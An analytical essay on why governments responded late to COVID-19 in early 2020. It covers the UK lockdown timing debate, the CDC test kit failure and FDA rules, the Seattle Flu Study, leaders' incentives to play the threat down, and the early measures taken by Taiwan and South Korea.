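Simon Wood, a mathematician at the University of Edinburgh, has argued that infections were falling before the lockdown began. If so, the lockdown did not cause the epidemic to stop growing.

In *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, Wood worked backwards from deaths to estimate when the people who died had been infected. Researchers know roughly how the time from infection to death varies between patients, so each day's deaths result from infections spread over the preceding weeks. Wood looked for the history of infections that best explained the daily deaths, with as few other assumptions as possible. He found that fatal infections were falling before 24 March, the first full day of lockdown. In Sweden, which never had a lockdown, they began to fall only a day or two later than in the UK.

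In a well-known earlier model from Imperial College, lockdowns accounted for most of the fall in infections. Wood reran it on British data with looser starting assumptions about how R could change, and it also showed infections falling before the lockdown order. He reports that later estimates from Britain's main infection surveys support his results.

Knock and colleagues disagree, since they found that only the national lockdowns consistently brought R below 1. The dispute is over a few days, and data on deaths are poorly suited to settling it. Some patients die within two weeks of infection and others after six, so a sharp turn in infections shows up as a gradual bend in deaths. Wood's curve also covers only fatal infections, mostly among older people, who may have started avoiding company before everyone else. Care homes complicate this further, because Knock and colleagues estimate that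 infections among their residents peaked between 31 March and 20 April, well after the order.

Wood's result weakens the case for the legal lockdown more than the case for acting sooner. If the advice of 16 March and the closures that followed were enough to reverse the epidemic, the same steps a week earlier would have reversed it when it was several times smaller. Hallett similarly thinks that if the measures of 16 March had come earlier, the lockdown might have been shorter and "conceivably" unnecessary. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* lists the measures she meant as social distancing and isolating people with symptoms along with their households.

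On 23 March nobody could have known whether the voluntary measures were working, because they were only a week old and infections took nine days or more to appear in the figures. SAGE estimated that London's intensive care units would be full in ten days, so waiting for the data would have used up most of the remaining time. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry rejected the criticism that the lockdown was a mistake (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). If the government had introduced the voluntary measures in early March, it could have waited to see their effect.

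### Misjudged growth or poor data

Ministers may have delayed in part because they mistook exponential growth for something close to a straight line, as participants did in experiments by Lammers, Crusius and Gast. Sedwill told the inquiry he could understand how "non-experts, not familiar with exponential movement" might have misjudged the virus's pace.

SAGE's modellers understood exponential growth, so this bias does not explain their error. They used the wrong doubling time in their calculations. Poor data is a better explanation, although the Italian figures suggest that they could have had better data. The timing also fits that explanation, if Vallance's dates are right. The modellers changed their advice as soon as they had the correct figure, and a lockdown followed within about a week.

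Neither explanation works as well for February. The worst case did not depend on the doubling time, because slower growth would have postponed the infections without preventing most of them. Ministers also did not need to grasp exponential growth to understand that 80% of the population might catch the virus. The bias may have made the danger seem distant, but the evidence for this is thin, because Sedwill was speaking years later and the experiments tested members of the public.

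The autumn of 2020 is even harder to reconcile with either explanation. By then Britain had far more testing and much better data, scientists had been predicting a second wave for months, and ministers had watched one exponential rise from start to finish. Hallett found that they still acted too late. She thought a short lockdown in September might have shortened or even prevented the one that began on 5 November. Bad data probably delayed Britain's response by a week or two in March. The rest of the delay seems to have come more from ministers' reluctance to impose certain and visible harm before the hospitals were filling, and Johnson also had his own political reasons to delay.

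## Why the United States could not test in February

Britain's modellers misread their case counts, but for most of February 2020 the United States could hardly tell whether the virus was spreading at home. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention alert *Update and Interim Guidance on Outbreak of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2020) listed 61 cases nationally as of 26 February. The government had repatriated 46 of these people from places with outbreaks, another 12 had recently travelled in China, and two lived with a patient. Only one, in California, had no known link to travel or to another case.

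The real epidemic was already much larger. *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state* (Bedford, Greninger and colleagues, 2020) compared the genomes of 455 viruses from the state and found that 84% probably descended from a single arrival in late January or early February. The paper estimated that this strain had been spreading around Seattle for three to six weeks before anyone found it in a person who hadn't travelled, and that it was doubling every 3.4 days.

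### The CDC's faulty kit

The CDC is usually the first American body to obtain samples of a new pathogen, so it makes the first test and sends it to state and local public health laboratories. This time the job went to a research laboratory with two or three scientists, which mainly studied SARS and a related disease, MERS. According to *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), an audit by the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, the lead scientist asked on 15 January for about 20 more people with experience in areas such as manufacturing and quality control, but only about 13 came, some of them part time.

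The test worked by copying short stretches of the virus's genetic material until there was enough to detect. Each of its three components contained primers, which mark the stretch to copy, and a probe, which gives off light when copying succeeds. Two components, N1 and N2, detected only the new virus. The third, N3, detected a stretch that the virus shares with related coronaviruses, and was included in case the virus mutated elsewhere. A patient tested positive only if all three components lit up. If only one or two did, the result was inconclusive.

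The CDC began shipping test kits on 5 February. Each laboratory had to check its kit on virus-free samples before using it on patients, and at many laboratories those samples gave a positive signal. Of the 115 laboratories with access to the test, 10 had reported problems with its N3 component by 10 February and 26 by 12 February. A few also had trouble with N1.

The CDC's own review, *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (Lee, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), found two separate faults in the shipped components. N1 gave false positives on 2% of blank samples because synthetic viral material had contaminated it, probably while the components were in a CDC laboratory for quality checks. N3 gave false positives on 97% because of a design flaw. Its probe could stick to one of its own primers, and the test then copied the pair as if they were virus. An FDA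 official who inspected the laboratories in February had blamed contamination alone and judged the design sound. Other batches of N3 failed on only 0.5% to 2% of blanks, and failures rose as the components aged, which may be why early checks missed the flaw.

Better quality control might still have caught the problem. The HHS Office of Inspector General found about four versions of the quality control procedures in use, and the team shipped the kits before finishing its checks. Managers asked for progress reports, but none of them oversaw the scientific work. NPR's *CDC Report*, drawing on an unreleased internal review, said that laboratory officials knew the kit had a high failure rate and sent it out anyway.

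The N3 component turned out to be unnecessary. When CDC scientists reanalysed 2,437 specimens for *US CDC Real-Time Reverse Transcription PCR Panel*, they got the same positive and negative results from N1 and N2 alone. But laboratories could not leave out N3 on their own, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates tests, had authorised the kit with three components. On 15 February the CDC began considering ways to use the existing kits. After the CDC supplied supporting data, the FDA let laboratories drop N3 on 26 February, 16 days after the first complaints.

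### The rule that kept other laboratories out

The United States has many advanced laboratories and would not normally depend on one test. Hospital and university laboratories often devise tests for their own patients, and the FDA had long allowed most of these tests without reviewing them first. But after the health secretary declared on 4 February that the outbreak justified the emergency use of unapproved tests, the FDA expected laboratories to obtain an emergency use authorisation before testing patients for the new virus.

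These authorisations are meant to speed things up. A manufacturer has to show only a reasonable belief that its product may work, a lower standard than ordinary approval requires. The emergency therefore eased the requirements for companies but added one for hospital laboratories that usually needed no permission.

The FDA authorised the CDC's test one day after receiving the complete application. No other test had authorisation until 29 February, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022). In South Korea, by contrast, private companies were supplying tests in February.

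Laboratories applying to the FDA had to prove their tests on samples containing the virus, which were scarce partly because the country was finding so few patients. The University of Washington began developing a test in mid-January but lacked suitable material to check it, according to *Modifying laboratory testing via home brew during the COVID-19 pandemic*. Its virology laboratory also struggled to learn what the FDA wanted. Keith Jerome, the laboratory's director, recalled that besides emailing the application, "legally you also had to mail a physical copy", according to the trade body RAPS. Other laboratories did not know they could apply.

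### Whom doctors could test

The CDC also limited which patients doctors should consider for testing. San Diego County's *Health Advisory Update* (2020) reproduces the criteria of 1 February. A patient with a fever or a cough qualified after close contact with a confirmed case. A patient with both a fever and respiratory symptoms qualified after travel to Hubei, or elsewhere in mainland China if the illness required a hospital stay. A footnote made an exception for hospital patients who belonged to a cluster of severe, unexplained illness.

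Like the early criteria in many other countries, the US testing criteria could find imported cases but were poorly suited to showing whether those cases had started outbreaks. Until 24 February, China was the only travel destination they named, but most of the viruses that scientists later sequenced in New York were related to European ones.

Saving the few available tests for the patients most likely to be infected was reasonable, but it also hid the shortage. On 21 February, after learning from the press that few laboratories were testing, the FDA asked the CDC for details. The CDC replied that only seven public health laboratories were using its test, but that these and its own facilities in Atlanta met the country's needs. This may have been true if need was measured by the number of patients who qualified for testing.

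The CDC widened its testing criteria on 28 February to include hospital patients with severe, unexplained respiratory illness. People with mild symptoms and no known exposure still did not qualify.

### The Seattle Flu Study

The Seattle Flu Study already had what it needed to look for local spread. Since 2018 it had collected nasal swabs from people with respiratory illness, who had agreed to tests for influenza and "other respiratory pathogens". *Research ethics in a pandemic* (Doerr and Wagner, 2020) describes what happened when the researchers tried to use those swabs.

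In early February, researchers at the Seattle Flu Study began asking state officials, the CDC and the FDA for permission to test for the new virus. After about two weeks of refusals, they began testing without permission. On 28 February they found the virus in a swab taken four days earlier from an adolescent in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, and told local health officials. The state laboratory confirmed the result.

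The CDC and the FDA ordered the study's researchers to stop testing stored samples, but said they could test new ones if participants signed a clearer consent form. In early March the University of Washington's ethics board disagreed, saying that in an emergency the researchers were obliged to test every sample. State regulators halted the testing of stored samples again on 9 March. Two weeks later the researchers moved the study's resources to a joint programme with public health authorities.

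The officials had reasons for objecting. Most of the study's laboratories lacked the certification that American law requires before a laboratory gives patients their results, and a wrong result can harm the person who receives it. The participants had not agreed to take part in a public health programme. Rules on consent grew out of abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers harmed men who had syphilis.

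Bedford and colleagues sequenced the virus from the first positive swab and shared the result with health agencies on 29 February. They credit the finding with the rapid introduction of social distancing in the Seattle area. The study eventually tested more than 10,000 samples. *Evidence for Limited Early Spread of COVID-19 Within the United States* gives the results by the date people provided them:

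| Samples collected | Number tested | Positive | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 20 February | 5,270 | 0 | 0% |
| Week from 21 February | 1,255 | 8 | 0.6% |
| Following week | 1,862 | 29 | 1.6% |

Bedford and colleagues estimated that on 1 March about 1.1% of people with acute respiratory illness in the area had the virus. Since about 4.5% of the population had a flu-like illness at the time, roughly 0.05% of all residents were infected, or some 2,000 people in a metropolitan area of about four million. That is more than 30 times the CDC's count for the whole country a few days earlier. Uncertainty in the 1.1% figure alone gives a range of about 900 to 3,600 infections, and the method leaves out people without symptoms.

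The table also suggests that the testing failure was only partly to blame for the late discovery. Even if the study had tested every swab as it arrived, it would have found nothing before 21 February, so permission in early February might have brought the discovery forward by only about a week. A week still mattered, because Seattle's outbreak was growing fourfold in that time. Hospitals testing their sickest patients might also have found the virus sooner than the study, which covered mostly milder illness.

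### The change of policy on 29 February

On 24 February the association representing public health laboratories asked the FDA to let some of its members use their own tests. The FDA changed its policy five days later. *In bid to rapidly expand coronavirus testing, U.S. agency abruptly changes rules* (Cohen, 2020) reported that the change followed severe criticism of the country's testing. Certified laboratories could check their own tests, notify the FDA and start testing, as long as they applied for authorisation within 15 working days. The FDA also accepted evidence from fewer patient samples. By then, patients with the virus had appeared in Seattle, and the University of Washington finished checking its test in one weekend.

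The new policy came 19 days after the first complaints about the CDC kit, long enough for an epidemic growing at Seattle's rate to multiply nearly fiftyfold. Seven laboratories notified the FDA in the policy's first week, and 65 had done so by late March. The HHS Office of Inspector General also reports that manufacturers released over a million tests under the CDC's authorisation in the first week of March, over five million in the second and over ten million in the third. Laboratories completed far fewer tests, partly because they ran short of swabs and chemicals.

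### Why the agencies took so long

The most charitable explanation is that each rule served a purpose in normal times and the agencies were slow to switch to emergency rules. Events after the FDA relaxed its policy support this. Of the first seven laboratories to use the relaxed policy, one withdrew its test because of contamination and three had problems with design or validation. The FDA later found such problems in 82 of 125 applications from laboratories. It had been even more lenient with antibody tests, which detect past infection, and by April it faced a "flood" of poor ones. FDA officials have since called the antibody policy flawed.

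Still, the rule did not keep out a faulty test in February, because the FDA had authorised the CDC's kit. The CDC had checked its first batch against different standards from those in its application, so the FDA's review offered less protection than it seemed to.

Others suspect that the agencies were protecting their authority. The CDC assured the FDA that testing was adequate when most public laboratories could not use its kit. Regulators stopped the Seattle study after it had found what the official system was missing. According to BuzzFeed News, an initial investigation criticised the small laboratory that made the test, although Congress, CDC leaders and successive administrations had neglected the agency's laboratories for decades.

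But some of the agencies' actions would be odd if they were defending a monopoly. The CDC published details of its test so that others could make their own. The FDA suggested bringing in outside manufacturers and encouraged the CDC to let other developers use its design and data. The inspector general's reports examined procedures more than motives, so they can't rule out self-protection, but slowness to change rules explains more of the evidence.

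The agencies already had legal ways to make exceptions, so the rules do not excuse the delay. Doerr and Wagner point out that federal research rules exempt public health activities, so the Seattle researchers would have needed no further consent if officials had designated their testing as a public health activity. The FDA changed its own policy without a new law. But the agencies had no clear standard for when to make exceptions. MedTech Dive reported that Congress's auditors later recommended that the FDA define when it will waive its requirements.

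In February most public laboratories were allowed to test but had no working kit. The Seattle researchers had a test that worked, but they lacked permission to use it. An exponential threat is visible only where someone is both able and allowed to measure it, which is why Yudkowsky later used the testing ban in his argument about AI. A clear trigger for emergency rules would help if the people in charge of it already suspect a problem. In Seattle the first sign of local spread came from a privately funded study outside both agencies, whose researchers found it only because they stopped waiting for an answer.

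## Why political leaders played the threat down

Earlier testing would have shown American leaders that the virus was spreading, but it might not have made them act. In February 2020, several prominent politicians in the United States and elsewhere had some warning of the danger and told the public to stay calm or carry on as usual. President Donald Trump said on tape that he had played the threat down on purpose, while others seem to have believed what they were saying. They all faced similar incentives, which made early action unattractive even to a leader who took the virus seriously.

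### What a leader gains by waiting

Suppose a leader has to decide in February whether to impose strict measures, without knowing whether the virus will spread. Voters will later see one of these results:

| | If the virus would have faded anyway | If the virus would have spread |
|---|---|---|
| The leader acts early | Closed businesses, few deaths | Closed businesses, few deaths |
| The leader waits | Open businesses, few deaths | Many deaths, then closed businesses |

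If a leader acts early and no disaster follows, voters can't easily tell whether the leader prevented one or closed businesses for nothing. A leader who waits may never have to decide whether to act. If the virus does spread, the leader can still act later and point out that most other governments waited too.

A leader who cared only about votes would act early if p × L were greater than C, where C is the points of support lost by acting early, p is the probability that the virus spreads, and L is the points lost if it spreads after the leader has waited. If acting early would lose 4 points and the virus had an even chance of spreading, L would have to be more than 8 points for this leader to act. Deaths matter in this calculation only if voters blame the leader for them. Real leaders presumably care about deaths for their own sake, which makes them readier to act than a leader who cared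 only about votes.

Fear of angry voters doesn't explain why governments also neglected preparations that would have angered few people, such as buying tests. Voters may give governments no credit for such work.

### What Trump knew and what he said

On 7 February, the day after a call with Xi Jinping, Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus passed through the air and was "more deadly than even your strenuous flus". He gave figures of 5% for the virus and less than 1% for flu, apparently meaning the share of patients who died. Woodward recorded the conversation, which is transcribed in Rev's *Donald Trump & Bob Woodward Covid Conversation Transcript* (2020).

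Three days later Trump told supporters in New Hampshire that, in theory, the virus "miraculously goes away" by April, as the weather warms. Later in February he tweeted that it was "very much under control in the USA". In March he likened it to seasonal flu on Fox News, saying, "We've never closed down the country for the flu." Michigan Public (2020) compared these statements with the recordings when Woodward's book came out in September.

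Trump's comparison with flu is the clearest contradiction, because he had told Woodward the opposite a month earlier. His claim that the virus was under control is harder to judge, since the CDC also thought in late February that containment had mostly worked. A person can also believe a virus is deadly and still hope that warm weather will stop it. The death rate Trump gave Woodward was far too high as a share of all infections. Later estimates put that rate at around 1%.

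Trump may have had an earlier warning. According to WRAL's *Trump admits minimizing the virus, Woodward reports in new book*, his national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, told him on 28 January that the virus was the "biggest national security threat" of his presidency. Trump told Woodward that he did not remember being told this.

Woodward interviewed Trump again on 19 March, six days after Trump declared a national emergency. Trump said that he had always wanted to play the virus down, and added, "I still like playing it down because I don't want to create a panic." Gittleson (2020) reported in *Trump admitted he deliberately played down coronavirus threat* that Trump defended himself in the same way in September, saying that he had not wanted people to be frightened.

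Leaders had reason to worry about panic. Frightened people may crowd into hospitals with mild symptoms and infect one another there, or buy up masks that nurses need. If the danger then passes, they may ignore the next warning. These are good reasons for a president to speak calmly and avoid guessing at death tolls in public, but much weaker reasons for saying a disease is like flu when he believes it is several times deadlier, because people use such comparisons to decide whether to visit an elderly parent.

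We would expect a leader who hid the danger only to prevent panic to prepare for it in private. The American record is mixed. By late February the government had restricted travel from China, quarantined citizens it brought home and asked Congress for $2.5 billion, which Democrats called too little. But most of the country's public health laboratories still could not test for the virus.

### Messonnier's warning and the stock market

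Nancy Messonnier, who directed the CDC's centre for immunisation and respiratory diseases, showed on 25 February that an official could warn the public without sounding hysterical. She told reporters that she expected the virus to spread in American communities, and that it was now more a question of when this would happen and how many people would become severely ill. According to the CDC's transcript, she had told her children at breakfast that they were not at risk yet but that the family should prepare for "significant disruption of our lives". She advised parents to ask schools about their closure plans and think about childcare, and suggested that workers find out whether they could work from home.

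Messonnier included the personal details deliberately. She later told congressional investigators that her earlier statements about the need to prepare had not had the same effect on the public (House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, *Interview of Nancy Messonnier*, 2021). She said her team wanted to convey urgency and get people's attention, and had never intended to scare them.

Even in this warning, Messonnier said that there was "no spread in the community", although the virus had been spreading around Seattle for weeks. The day before, CDC modellers had shown colleagues a slide saying that the country had probably missed some imported cases, for instance around New York. Missed imported cases do not necessarily mean a missed outbreak, and Messonnier maintained that her remarks were accurate on the information available. Still, the public heard a slightly more reassuring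 account than the modellers had given inside the agency.

The warning came during a sharp fall in share prices, and its effect on that fall is easy to exaggerate. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had reached a record high the previous Wednesday. It lost 3.4% on Monday 24 February and another 3% on Tuesday, the day Messonnier spoke. Over the four trading days after that high, it lost 7.6%, or $2.14 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Stocks sink, bonds soar on fears virus will stunt economy* (2020). These figures imply that more than half of the loss came before her warning.

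The CDC seems to have affected Tuesday's trading. Sherman (2020), in *Why the stock market lost another 3% today*, reported that stocks looked set to recover that morning but fell after the agency issued new travel warnings. WGCU's *Dow Drops 1,900 Points In 2 Days As Markets Sell Off* (2020) attributed the sell-off to both rising case numbers abroad and the warning from American health officials. Nobody can say confidently how much of the day's loss each cause produced.

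For a politician, the timing of a fall in stock prices matters more than its exact cause. Television can report the fall within hours of a candid warning, while any infections the warning prevents would have taken more than a week to appear in the figures. But investors were learning about a real threat to company profits, so the fall was not necessarily a panic, and a president who withheld the information could only have postponed the loss.

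That afternoon Larry Kudlow, Trump's chief economic adviser, told the business channel CNBC, "We have contained this. I won't say airtight, but pretty close to airtight." Health officials held a second briefing, which Messonnier thought matched her facts but perhaps not her urgency. The next day Trump insisted that the virus's spread to the United States was not "inevitable", according to Hot Air's *Messonnier, Birx detail political interference in last year's coronavirus response* (2021).

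Messonnier heard that Trump was angry about her briefing. Within a few days the health secretary, Alex Azar, called her, and she remembered being upset afterwards. Hot Air describes the call as a reprimand. Azar's words are unknown because a government lawyer invoked executive privilege when the investigators asked. Messonnier testified that nobody told her to tone down her language.

After 9 March the CDC held no public briefings of its own until 12 June. Messonnier considered it normal for the White House to take over communication as an epidemic grows. Her testimony therefore supports a milder charge than censorship, that the White House replaced the people most willing to give unwelcome forecasts with people who had more reason to avoid them. Even without an order, other officials could also infer from the president's reported anger that such forecasts were unwelcome.

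One of the CDC's slides stated that the White House worried about how an outbreak would affect Trump's re-election. Messonnier explained that the slide came from staff who summarised news coverage, so it is evidence of what journalists were reporting, not of Trump's motive.

### Johnson in Greenwich and Sala in Milan

Boris Johnson mentioned the virus in a speech on free trade at Greenwich on 3 February, days after Britain left the European Union and four days after the WHO declared an international emergency. The virus took up part of one sentence. Johnson (2020), in *PM speech in Greenwich*, warned that "new diseases such as coronavirus" might set off a panic and lead countries to cut themselves off from trade "beyond what is medically rational". He offered Britain as the country that would speak up for the freedom to buy and sell.

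The passage did not contradict the official advice at the time, though it reads badly in hindsight. The WHO's emergency committee had just recommended against restrictions on travel or trade. Britain's risk level was still "moderate" on 11 February, according to the Health Foundation's *Matt Hancock states that coronavirus risk remains 'moderate' in update to parliament* (2020). But Hancock, the health secretary, also said that the situation would get worse before it got better. Johnson did not receive the detailed paper on the worst case until later that month.

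Johnson seems to have thought that overreaction was the greater danger, and nothing in this record suggests that he privately held Trump's view of the virus. His belief also suited him politically, because he had just won the freedom to negotiate trade deals and wanted to talk about them. A leader in that position can play down a threat without lying, just by being slower to look for evidence that would spoil his plans.

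In Milan the pressure came from local business. On 27 February the mayor, Giuseppe Sala, shared a video with the slogan "Milano non si ferma" (Milan does not stop). Bars were reopening that day after a curfew that began the previous Sunday, and nss magazine's *Milano doesn't stop* (2020) welcomed the end of a "48-hour nightmare". The video praised the people of Milan for the economic results they achieve "because each day we are not afraid".

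Eleven days later Italy locked down the whole country. At the European doubling time of three days, infections would have grown about thirteenfold in that time. The Rio Times (2020) reported that, a month after the campaign began, Sala called it a mistake and said that no one had yet understood the power of the virus. That may well have been true of him, but some officials had understood enough to be worried. The authorities had closed Milan's bars because of the virus only days before the video, and Messonnier had given her warning two days before it.

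### Voters reward relief more than preparation

Good evidence from before the pandemic supports the idea that voters ignore prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined county results from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of federal spending and of damage from floods, storms, earthquakes and other disasters. They tested whether the president's party did better in a county after the government had spent more there. They compared each county with itself over time and removed national swings, so that a county's usual politics would not be mistaken for an effect of spending.

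Increasing relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in the three years before an election raised the vote share of the president's party by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on votes.

It did have a large effect on damage. The researchers estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented $7.37 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in total. The second figure assumes that the benefits shrink by 6% a year as the investments wear out, and discounts future savings at 4% a year. Both figures are averages, so the next project in line would probably save less. Even so, spending moved in the other direction:

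| Three years before the election of | Relief per person | Preparedness per person | Preparedness for each dollar of relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | $0.28 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 | $0.14 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 | $0.03 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 | $0.05 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 | $0.01 |

The table leaves out grants to firefighters, which grew after the attacks of September 2001 and mainly funded preparation for terrorism. Including them raises the last figure to $0.05.

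Healy and Malhotra also tested several explanations for the voters' indifference. The best predictor was who received the money. Voters rewarded direct payments to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not relief that went to communities, such as help clearing debris. Short memories did not seem to explain the indifference, because the results were similar for the year before the election alone. Confusion over which president deserved the credit did not seem to explain it either, since voters also ignored projects that began and ended within one presidential term.

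This last result makes the study harder to apply to the pandemic, because voters may have been rewarding payments to themselves more than action after a disaster. Either way, the implication was discouraging for a leader in February 2020, since a working test or a plan for hospitals benefits everyone a little but gives no voter any money.

Voters' indifference may be changeable. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes later research that found opponents of preparedness lacked information about its benefits more than they lacked personal experience of disasters. If so, leaders could win some support for early action by explaining its benefits, but they would first have to admit the danger.

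### Leaders who faced re-election

Massimo Pulejo and Pablo Querubín found that leaders who could run again imposed weaker restrictions when the next election was nearer. Their paper, *Electoral concerns reduce restrictive measures during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), compares leaders by whether a constitutional term limit barred them from running again and how soon the next election was due. Constitutions usually settle both in advance, so neither depends on how badly the virus hit a country. They discuss the paper with Méndez Beck in *COVID-19 Governance Series*.

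In *Elections and policies*, Grechyna (2024) studied countries that held elections between 2020 and 2022, controlling for their cases and deaths. In the first half of the pandemic, governments eased restrictions before elections but did not change their economic support. This suggests that politicians expected restrictions to lose them votes.

Georgia had a parliamentary election on 31 October 2020, and its government was reluctant to bring back unpopular restrictions that autumn. Earlier that month, the prime minister said that "the political process comes first", according to *The Approach to the COVID-19 Pandemic in Georgia*. That analysis cites an independent estimate that the election led to at least 100,000 extra cases and 1,250 extra deaths. The estimate covers the whole election, including campaign rallies, so the lack of restrictions accounts for only part of it.

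### Why approval came too late to help in February

Any politicians who expected voters to punish lockdowns in the spring of 2020 were wrong. In *The effect of COVID-19 lockdowns on political support* (2021), Damien Bol, Marco Giani, André Blais and Peter Loewen compared people who answered an online survey just before their country's lockdown began with people who answered just after. The survey happened to be running in Western Europe in March and April. Support for the party of the prime minister or president rose, as did trust in government and satisfaction with democracy.

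The timing of the survey makes the cause uncertain. Lockdowns began as deaths were climbing, and people often support their government in a crisis whatever it does. *How COVID-19 affects voting for incumbents*, a study of French local elections, gives one possible reason, which is that voters may feel a crisis "is not a good time for a change".

Such support can also fade quickly. In *Multi-player electoral engineering and COVID-19 in the Polish presidential elections in 2020*, Flis and Kaminski (2022) describe how President Andrzej Duda's ratings rose well above the 50% he needed for a first-round victory after Poland responded quickly to the virus. His government tried to hold the election on 10 May as planned, while the opposition fought for a delay. By the new date, 28 June, his ratings had fallen substantially, and he needed a second round in July to win.

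Evidence is mixed on whether voters later punished leaders for a bad outcome. *Being close to an election does not make health more politically relevant* (Acharya, Gerring and Reeves, 2021) describes survey experiments run in India, Britain and the United States early in the pandemic, and again in the United States three weeks before the November election. Participants blamed the government for letting the virus spread, but the information the researchers gave them did not change their support for the incumbent.

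Leonardo Baccini, Abel Brodeur and Stephen Weymouth found a different result in actual votes. In *The COVID-19 pandemic and the 2020 US presidential election* (2021), they compared how Trump's vote share changed between 2016 and 2020 in American counties with different numbers of cases. Because counties with many cases may differ politically from others for unrelated reasons, they also used the share of workers in meat-processing plants, where outbreaks were common, to help isolate differences in cases that politics had not caused. Trump lost votes where there were more cases, and a simple calculation suggested that he would probably have won the election if there had been 5% fewer cases.

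That calculation extends differences between counties to the whole country, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. The two studies could also both be right, because a shift of votes too small for a survey experiment to detect can decide a close election.

The findings that voters ignore prevention and that they reward lockdowns seem to conflict mostly because of when researchers measured opinion. In late March people could see hospitals filling and knew what a lockdown was for. In early February a lockdown would have looked more like the flood defences that voters in the older study did not reward, and it would also have closed people's workplaces. Leaders could not count on winning approval later either, because much of that approval depended on people seeing the danger, and successful early action would have kept it from becoming visible.

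This explains reluctance to impose strict measures better than it explains Trump's behaviour over the whole year. If Baccini, Brodeur and Weymouth are even roughly right, he had a strong electoral interest in fewer cases by November. A falling stock market gave him a reason to sound reassuring that week, and he seems to have given it more weight than an election eight months away. Part of the failure was therefore poor judgement about his own interests, which better incentives alone would not have corrected. Incentives also did not stop every government from acting. South Korea's officials were preparing for the virus in January, although the country had a parliamentary election due in April 2020.

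## How Taiwan and South Korea acted in January

In January 2020, Taiwan and South Korea treated the news from Wuhan as a likely emergency while they had few or no patients of their own. They knew little that other governments did not, but both had suffered from earlier coronavirus outbreaks. Taiwan concentrated on stopping the virus at its border, and South Korea on preparing to test large numbers of people.

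### Taiwan's border and its command centre

Taiwan had reason to expect a bad epidemic. It lies 81 miles from the Chinese coast, about 850,000 of its 23 million citizens lived in mainland China, and 2.7 million people had visited from the mainland in 2019. In an early model, it had the second-highest risk of importing cases.

On 31 December, the day Wuhan announced its cluster of pneumonia cases, Taiwanese officials began boarding direct flights from the city and checking passengers for fever and signs of pneumonia before letting them off. From 5 January they also looked for anyone with a fever or respiratory symptoms who had been to Wuhan in the past 14 days. They screened suspected cases for 26 known viruses, since they had no test for the new one. On 20 January, when China confirmed that the virus passed from person to person, Taiwan activated its Central Epidemic Command Center, which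 put the health minister in charge of coordinating the other ministries. *Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan* (Wang, Ng and Brook, 2020), published in the medical journal JAMA, gives this chronology.

The inspections delayed only a few planeloads of people, and officials could have ended the checks at any time if the outbreak had proved minor. They must have missed some cases, because a passenger infected the day before would have looked healthy. *Enhancing Data Linkage to Break the Chain of COVID-19 Spread* (Lo, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives figures for a later period, when Taiwan could test travellers as they landed. Of the 356 imported cases confirmed by the end of June, only 141 tested positive on arrival. Most of the others were found during quarantine, which Taiwan began requiring of travellers from China in late January and of everyone from 19 March. Quarantine therefore did at least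 as much as the airport checks to detect imported cases.

Wang and colleagues count at least 124 measures that Taiwan's command centre produced between 20 January and 24 February, more than three a day. Drastic measures included barring residents of Wuhan on 23 January, a week before the WHO's committee advised against travel restrictions, and barring all Chinese nationals on 6 February. The list also includes cleaning standards for taxis and a plan to punish people who sold masks from claw machines. The total shows how hard the government was working, but it gives little evidence of which measures kept the virus out.

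Taiwan tightened its rules one step at a time, much as Britain did in March. Taiwan could do this safely because it started with almost no infections, and a few doublings of a very small number do little harm.

### Travel records and masks

During the SARS outbreak of 2003, some infected people in Taiwan hid their travel history to avoid quarantine, and hospitals had no way to check it. One regional hospital had to shut. In 2020 the government joined two databases so that hospitals could check patients' travel history.

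1. Nearly everyone in Taiwan belongs to a single public health insurance scheme and shows its smart card when visiting a doctor.
2. On 27 January the insurer and the immigration agency linked their records, so that a patient's travel over the previous 14 days appeared alongside the medical file. This took one day.
3. If the travel history and symptoms suggested COVID-19, the system alerted the doctor, who could put on protective equipment and arrange a test.

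By 18 February every hospital, clinic and pharmacy had access. The work went quickly because the insurer had already spent years building the system. Lo and colleagues explain that it was meant to prevent misuse of medical services and make prescribing safer.

Taiwan also searched for infections it might have missed. In February it retested 113 patients with severe respiratory symptoms who had tested negative for flu, this time for COVID-19, and found one case. American testing rules then made this kind of search difficult.

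Masks ran short in Taiwan during SARS, and people bought them in a panic. This time the government had 44 million surgical masks in stock, a little under two per person. It banned exports on 24 January, requisitioned factory output a week later and sent soldiers to work on the production lines. From 6 February people could use their insurance cards to buy two masks a week at about 17 US cents each, on days set by whether the card number was odd or even.

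Taiwan's post office delivered 250 masks a day to each of 6,567 pharmacies and health centres, or about 1.6 million in total. At two masks per person, that would have supplied only a quarter of the population each week. Rationing distributed the limited supply, but ending the shortage required more production. Manufacturers had the capacity to make 2.4 million masks a day in late January, and daily output reached 5 million by mid-February. In June the government let people buy more than their ration.

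### South Korea's test makers

On 27 January, during the Lunar New Year holiday, South Korean health officials called representatives of more than 20 medical companies to a conference room in a Seoul railway station. The country had four known cases. The officials said they needed a test immediately and promised to approve it quickly. Lee Sang-won of the Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC) recalled, "We were very nervous," in a Reuters investigation reprinted by the Taipei Times (2020).

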